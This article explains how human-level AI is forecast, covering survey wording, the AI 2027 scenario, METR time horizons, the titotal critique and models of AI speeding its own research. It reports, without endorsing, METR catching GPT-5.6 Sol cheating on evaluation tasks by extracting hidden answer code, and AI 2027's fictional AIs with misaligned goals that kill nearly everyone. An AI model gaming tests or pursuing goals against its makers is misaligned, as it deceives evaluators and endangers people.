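# Forecasting human-level AI from compounding gains and remaining blockers

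## What do these forecasts predict, and what are they made of?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People have been predicting its arrival date for decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 changed the year to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, chose 2029 in 1999 and has kept to it. Both men compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast of a different kind, says this old method has held up surprisingly well.

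A newer family of forecasts works from two lists. The first contains gains that the forecaster expects to build on each other: better reasoning, longer memory, tool use, and AI's help in developing the next AI. The second contains blockers, which are abilities that AI still lacks and must acquire before the milestone, such as reliability, working for long stretches without supervision, learning on the job, and a grounded model of how the world behaves. The forecaster assigns a rate to each gain and a delay to each blocker, then calculates a date from them. People need to agree on which event is being forecast before they can debate the rates and delays.

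### What counts as human level

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. It mostly adopts one close to OpenAI's founding charter, AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it makes up "most". Large surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for machines that could carry out most professions about as well as a typical person. Hendrycks and colleagues instead treated general intelligence as a score in 2025, assessing models on ten human abilities and putting GPT-4 at 27% and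 GPT-5 at 57%.

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI in its own modelling and instead uses a series of milestones. The lowest is the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides coding ability, a SAR has research taste, the judgement needed to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the top human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project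 proposes a test for TED-AI that someone could in principle run, which is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

None of these milestones requires a robot, and an AC doesn't need to know any law or medicine. A system can also reach them before anyone outside the company uses it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

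A survey from autumn 2023 suggests that wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The pooled forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), based on 1,714 answers, reached a 50% chance in 2047. They also asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that pooled forecast reached 50% in 2116.

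The forecasts for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, though the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. That wording does not support Sarma and colleagues' description of full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap. Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect, but they allow that some respondents may have pictured adoption anyway, or that thinking about truck drivers and surgeons first may have shifted their expectations. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

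Even the HLMI date depends on how the question is worded. Respondents asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed years gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away. The familiar 2047 is therefore one of several dates from the survey, along with roughly 2040, 2057 and 2116.

### The five parts

A forecast of this kind has a starting level, drivers with growth rates, an assumption about how the drivers combine, blockers with removal times, and a threshold.

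Forecasts need a scale for the starting level, and a common choice is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. An AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI itself may finish in minutes. Its 80% time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time, is shorter.

Drivers are the trends that push the level up. Two of the largest are more computing power and better algorithms, which modellers often combine into a single quantity called effective compute. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project defines it as the computation used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for gains in algorithms and data. If a company trains with ten times the computation, and its new methods need half as much for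 the same result, effective compute rises twentyfold.

The drivers may simply multiply, or they may also form a feedback loop, because better AI speeds up the people who develop AI. This speedup is called uplift, and an uplift of 2 means that people work twice as fast. Uplift depends on which work is measured. A programmer may write code twice as fast while the company's research as a whole speeds up much less, because it also has to wait for experiments to run.

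An invented example shows how the remaining parts can change the forecast date even when measurements of current AI stay the same. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and doubles every six months, and the milestone requires a working month, about 160 hours. That takes a little over seven doublings, or three years and eight months. Suppose there is also a blocker, learning on the job, that takes two years to remove. This delays the date by two years if researchers can start on it only once the horizon is long enough, but causes no delay if they can work on it in the meantime. Raising the threshold from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours adds 22 months to the time the horizon takes to reach it.

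### *AI 2027*

Sarma and colleagues call *AI 2027* the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling up current methods leads to AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the group; Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 the first AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress in algorithms 50% faster, in January 2027 Agent-2 triples it, and in March 2027 Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, follows later that year, with warning signs that its goals differ from those of its makers.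 The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a committee of government and company officials votes to keep racing or slow down. If the race continues, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, arrives by the end of 2027, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down long enough to keep its AI on humanity's side.

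Numerical forecasts accompany the story, covering computing power, security, the AIs' goals, when coding will be automated and how fast AI will advance after that. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder in-house. A company meets the definition if it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. One of the paper's two models extends the trend in time horizons up to a threshold. The other estimates when AI will reach a near-maximum score on a benchmark of research engineering, then adds months for each gap between that benchmark and real work. Lifland, Jurkovic and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch then adjusted for what the models left out. All five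 assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains.

| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no estimate |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
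| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every forecaster's all-things-considered date is later than the models' dates, and all of these dates are later than March 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the story. The story kept its earlier date partly for a practical reason. Lifland told AXRP that the team did the timelines forecast late in the project, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The companion forecast, on how fast later developments follow the automation of coding, helped to space the story's milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly set out the authors' reasoning.

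### One story and many possible dates

A scenario describes a single path, while a probability distribution spreads belief over all the paths a forecaster can imagine. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). Real details depend on one another, so their joint chance can be well above what independence implies. Lifland argues, for instance, that if full coding automation comes early, the steps after it will probably come quickly too. But the joint chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely detail. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in *AI 2027*, and by that estimate the full story can be no more likely than that.

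Choosing the most likely event at every step would not fix this. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%. The authors tried to include enough upheaval to keep the story from being too calm, but Lifland now thinks they probably included too little.

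According to a note added to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year, and their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, likewise suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive before today but could take many decades. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder, for example, had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085.

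Many people read *AI 2027* as a point prediction anyway. After the group published its new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran articles about an expert who had revised the date of humanity's possible destruction. Several compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) still called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment". The group is partly to blame, since it put the year in the title and, as it concedes, did not report its old medians very prominently. The forecasts did move later, though. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to about the start of 2035.

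It has since swung back. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They gave TED-AI, a separate milestone, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The update's title, which has the intelligence explosion happening in 2027 "after all", is more definite than these forecasts.

### Other routes to a date

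Surveys and prediction markets give a date without the assumptions behind it, so a critic can challenge only the question and the choice of respondents. These methods do pool many views, and markets react quickly to news. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They add that such platforms need checkable criteria, which narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

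The AI Futures Model builds on earlier compute-based models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a human brain and projected when developers would have that much, with a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's successor model added the feedback from AI to AI research and originally gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Model kept effective compute from this work but stopped using the brain as a benchmark. It originally set the level required for an Automated Coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

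## How are gains in reasoning, memory and tool use turned into a date?

Forecasters use "compounding" to mean two things. One is the multiplication of separate drivers, as when computing power and better algorithms combine into effective compute. The other is steady percentage growth in a single measured quantity, such as the time horizon. By multiplying drivers, a forecaster can estimate how much larger the inputs to AI will be in a future year, but still has to judge what AI built with those inputs could do. Extending a trend gives the ability directly, but only on the kind of task the trend measures, and only if whatever caused the past growth continues.

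### Multiplying the drivers

In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a case for AGI by 2030 based on four drivers: larger base models, training those models to reason, letting them think for longer, and building software around them so they can act as agents.

A base model learns by predicting text. Todd estimated that companies were increasing the computation used for this training more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms were making each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Effective compute, which combines the two gains, was therefore growing about twelvefold a year, or roughly 250,000-fold over five years. Todd put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 300,000-fold and expected another of the same size by around 2028.

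In reasoning training, the developer gives a base model problems with checkable answers, has it write out its working, and reinforces the working that led to right answers. The base model must already be fairly good, because if it never gets near a right answer, the developer has nothing to reinforce. Todd's main evidence came from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer. GPT-4 did little better than chance on it in 2023. OpenAI then applied reasoning training to a later model, GPT-4o, to produce o1, which scored about 70%, roughly level with the experts. Developers can also train the next model on the correct solutions, so that it can attempt harder problems and produce more training material.

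Longer thinking depends on reasoning training. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute before its mistakes piled up, and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. To make an agent, a developer gives the reasoning model a memory and some tools, then runs it in a loop where it plans, acts through a tool, stores the result and revises the plan. Memory and tools add little until the reasoning is reliable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a twenty-step job about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time.

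Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar calculation in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated about half an order of magnitude per year from computation, about half from algorithms, and an extra amount from "unhobbling", which means getting more out of a model through tools, reasoning and other methods. From the total, he judged AGI by 2027 plausible. Counting in orders of magnitude turns multiplication into addition, which makes it very easy to add another source of gains, or to count the same one twice under different names.

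Todd's list of drivers can double-count gains in several places, partly because the drivers use the same chips. Todd thought developers could raise spending on reasoning training from about $1 million, the likely cost of that stage for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to $1 billion. But computation used for reasoning training or thinking time can't also go into a larger base model, and Todd says in a note that larger base models may arrive late for this reason. Thinking time is also partly a substitute for training. Todd draws on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that letting a model think 100,000 times longer gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more training computation, so multiplying the other gains by the full 100,000 would overstate the total. Longer thinking mostly lets a customer buy future performance early, for example by paying $100,000 in 2026 for an answer that might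 cost $1 in 2028.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency as the fall in computation needed to reach a given score. If they take the score after reasoning training or with tools switched on, the efficiency figure already includes those gains, and adding them as separate drivers would count them twice.

Todd forecast what AI would be able to do in 2028 by extending trends in benchmark scores, including METR's time horizons. He used the four drivers to argue that the trends would last, rather than multiplying them to calculate a date. This is a sound use of the drivers because the benchmark scores already reflect all four. A forecaster who extends the trend and then moves the date earlier because of reasoning training has counted reasoning training twice.

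### How long the inputs can keep growing

Todd thought the drivers could continue at their current pace until 2028, and that growth in computation would probably slow between then and 2032, partly because of money. A training run of the size he called GPT-6 would cost about $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of annual profits of $50–100 billion. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, more than those companies earn in a year, and the one after that would cost trillions. Electricity would run short at a similar point. At the rate of chip sales when Todd was writing, AI chips would use over 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could perhaps make five times as many by switching over capacity it uses for phones, but making fifty times as many would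 be very hard.

Todd considered data the most likely shortage for base models but expected there to be enough for a GPT-6-sized run by 2028. Reasoning training eases the problem because models write their own worked solutions, though only in fields such as mathematics and coding where answers are easy to check. Researchers are also scarce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and because each discovery tends to make the next one harder, the field needs a growing workforce to keep up a constant pace.

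The slowdown could be severe even if nothing stops. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute increases 300,000-fold in about five years, but the same increase would take about fifteen and a half years if computation and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year. Todd therefore expected the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall after about 2030, unless AI had by then taken over enough of the research to keep progress going. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, but said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

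On a steady trend, a milestone that is twice as hard as expected arrives one doubling time later. If limits slow the growth of inputs around 2030, the same misjudgement could make the forecast several years too early. Much of the long tail in these forecasts comes from that possibility.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts extend METR's trend. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined 66 new short tasks with two existing collections of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR contracted skilled professionals to do them and, for most tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful completion times. It used an estimate where it had no reliable time.

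Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For an AI with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

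An AI with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having even odds on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long a new hire or freelancer would take, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. An AI can't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems, because METR wants tasks that can't be split up and handed to many workers at once.

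Horizons vary widely between fields. METR (2026) reports that they are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

METR originally found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In early 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured many of the models again. Its estimate of the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for 2024 onwards fell from 109 to 89. Much of that change came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the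 trend steeper.

The fast pace is plausibly temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (the method behind reasoning training) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company can multiply its spending on a small budget item much faster than it can multiply its whole budget, but not once that item makes up a large share of the budget.

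The growth rate of METR's time horizons holds up well against errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with allowances for uncertain task times and for people who had tried a task and failed, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less robust. A consistent error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to have stronger people working on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

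### From a trend to a date

If the horizon today is h, the milestone needs a horizon of H, and each doubling takes d months, then the wait in months is

T = d × log₂(H/h)

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so 16 hours is a convenient starting point. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which is just under seven doublings. That takes 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and 49 months if each takes seven.

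The doublings might also get quicker. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first n doublings then take a total of 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, and the working-year threshold is only 21 months away. The table gives the wait for other thresholds.

| Horizon needed, starting from 16 hours | Doublings | 4 months each | 7 months each | 4 months, then 10% shorter each time |
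|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months | 26 months |
| A thousand working years | 16.9 | 68 months | 119 months | 33 months |

Under the assumption in the last column, the AI reaches any finite horizon in less than 40 months, because the infinite series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... adds up to 4 / 0.1 = 40.

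The table also gives a sense of which errors matter. Getting today's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months if doublings take four months. The threshold matters much more, because forecasters disagree about it far more widely. METR chose one working month, partly because a new employee takes about that long to become useful. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) explains that its forecasters chose a higher threshold because they were predicting the arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the economically transformative AI that METR had in mind. They also doubted that success on METR's tidy tasks would carry over fully to real work.

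In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which they chose by weighing METR's seven-month trend against faster recent ones. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at about six working weeks. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of about six months on real work, which might correspond to ten years on METR's tasks. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

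Lifland and Jurkovic also had to choose how doubling times would change. Lifland gave 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave these 50%, 40% and 10%. Without their other adjustments, Jurkovic's threshold is about ten doublings away, which would take 45 months at a constant pace and 29 months at the accelerating one. Lifland's would take 73 and 37 months. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the date by more than two years at a constant pace but by less than eight months at the accelerating one.

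The model then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI in-house than the public can use. It also sped everything up to account for AI's help with AI research. The forecasters gave most of these quantities as ranges, and a simulation repeatedly drew values from them to produce a spread of dates.

### The argument over accelerating growth

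In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model, mainly objecting to the 10% assumption for the reason shown in the table's last column. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even if it starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The date depends heavily on the 10%: a 5% reduction would double the 45 months, and a 15% reduction would cut them to 30. Yet the model treated 10% as a fixed number with no uncertainty.

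titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030 one had gone to infinity, and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. METR itself had tried a hyperbolic curve, which also shoots up to infinity at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025, and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. The data then available gave no good reason to prefer this particular curve, and the case for it had to rest on an argument about why long tasks should get easier to extend.

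Lifland and Jurkovic argued that people find the step from one-month to two-month projects smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job requires years of experience. The longer steps might be harder still for AI, because it learns from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects.

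In its reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the group conceded a good deal:

- The code contained a mistake in how it increased the speedup from AI's help with research. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later.
- The reasoning for accelerating growth had been "underdeveloped", and one of the supporting arguments was wrong.
- A widely shared graph of the horizon in *AI 2027* did not come from the model. The group later found that the code behind the graph also had a bug, which made its curve steeper in 2025 than the authors had intended.

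The group applied every correction from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of its own. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model then moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group kept accelerating growth in its forecast, though, and said it should have given this a probability above 45%. Its main argument starts from METR's definition of a task's length as the time a person takes to do it. An AI that could do everything people can do, with a high enough success rate, would have no longest task, so its time horizon would be infinite. If developers ever build such an AI, the horizon has to go from finite to infinite in finite time, which exponential growth can't do. METR's original paper makes the same point. The group also argues that very long projects all draw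 on similar skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that gets better at these will improve at many long tasks together.

The argument from infinity is strong support for where the curve ends up but much weaker support for when it starts to bend, which a forecast for the next few years depends on. The group thinks it unlikely, but possible, that growth stays close to exponential until shortly before the end. Its view of the timing rests mainly on Lifland's intuition. Lifland compared the difficulty of different steps without looking at what his answers would imply. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By that estimate, the original curve bends too early and then not sharply enough. The group's next model used a median of 8%, applied to the effective compute that each doubling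 needs instead of to calendar time.

The reply to the 15-nanosecond example was that titotal had changed only one input. If doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, then an AI with a far shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. That is a fair answer about how to use the model, but it adds no support for the 10% figure.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, worked out how hard METR's tasks are for AI, separately from how long they take people. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier jump between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so the tasks may also explain part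 of the apparent acceleration in those years.

It can't be the full explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. METR estimated a time horizon of about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one every four months or slightly less. This is clearly faster than doubling every seven months, but it is about the same as METR's average since 2023, so it gives little sign that doublings are still getting shorter. The twelve-hour estimate is also too uncertain to show whether they are.

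### Why the measure is failing at the top

METR needs tasks that an AI sometimes fails in order to place it on the scale. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Most of the shorter tasks no longer help much. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, which gives almost no information about whether its horizon is eight hours or twenty.

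METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to twenty. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, leaving out the tasks it had made public cuts the estimate from twelve hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Surprisingly, the estimate also drops, to nine hours, if METR counts the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Those few failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

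In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month cheating made matters worse. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids, and it caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing so more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In its report on the model, METR (2026) gives three results:

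| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 30 months |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 19 months |
| As successes | over 270 hours | under 12 months |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The last column, calculated with the earlier formula, shows that the way cheating is scored can now move the date by a year and a half, nearly as much as the choice between doubling times of four and seven months.

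Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee points out that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs. Month-long work that a program can grade is also hard to find. Longer projects tend to depend more on other people, have goals that change along the way, and produce results that reasonable people judge differently.

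METR has since begun to test that kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

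In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the gap between benchmark results and real work is already wide enough to discredit the extrapolations. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, and concludes that the time horizon on real work is far shorter than METR's benchmark implies. At 80% success, the horizon on work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. However, four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

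If Naam is right that AI's time horizon is shorter on real work than on benchmarks, but both horizons grow at the same rate, a forecaster can allow for the gap by raising the threshold. Lifland did this when he required a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks to represent six months of real work. If horizons double every four months, a real-work horizon that is a sixteenth of the benchmark horizon lags it by a constant 16 months. Slower growth on real work would be more serious, because the delay would lengthen with every doubling.

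## How is AI's help with its own development modelled?

A trend extrapolated from past data reflects only the help AI gave researchers during the period the data covers. If that help grows, progress should be faster than the trend predicts, and a forecaster who expects this has to estimate how much faster.

### The feedback loop

A company with a better AI can use it to do some of the company's research. The research then yields more results, including better algorithms, which the company uses to train a still better AI on the same chips.

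Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe each link in this loop with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength. Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient makes AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability makes the company find improvements 0.3% faster. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

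Past discoveries also affect the rate of new ones directly. They provide a larger base to build on but use up the easy ideas. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised the rate of improvement by 0.5% without AI's help, efficiency would grow by a smaller percentage each year unless the company kept adding researchers. Adding a loop strength of 0.6 brings the total to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the algorithms improve, even with the same people and chips. At a loop strength of 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and the percentage growth rate would fall.

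The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because progress could slow even with AI doing all of the research, if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

A total that stays above 1 leads to hyperbolic growth. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that real systems usually hit friction long before growth becomes infinite, so their growth follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where that friction would begin for automated AI research.

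### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around this loop. The calculation repeats five steps:

1. Effective compute determines how capable the company's AI is.
2. The AI's capability determines how many coding tasks it can do. The model combines human and AI coders, then takes roughly the square root of the total, because programmers working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another. A hundred times as many coders therefore work only about ten times as fast.
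3. Coding labour and the computing power set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company gets through.
4. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile originally had 3.7. Multiplying taste by the number of experiments gives research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns, and this increases effective compute for the next round.

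Coding matters most until the Automated Coder arrives. After that, the company has plenty of coders but not enough chips to run the experiments they could write, so further gains in coding add less and less. Research taste then matters most because it gets more out of each experiment. The forecasters were very uncertain how severe the chip shortage would be. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to about 200 times the normal pace. Some of the model's other inputs come from data, but many are intuitive guesses.

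More careful modelling of how AI speeds up its own development delayed the forecast by about five years. With median settings and accelerating time horizons, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The older model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, software progress would stay twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Another year came from including experiment compute, about a year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the last from new parameter estimates. The group says that these modelling changes moved its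 views more than new evidence about AI did.

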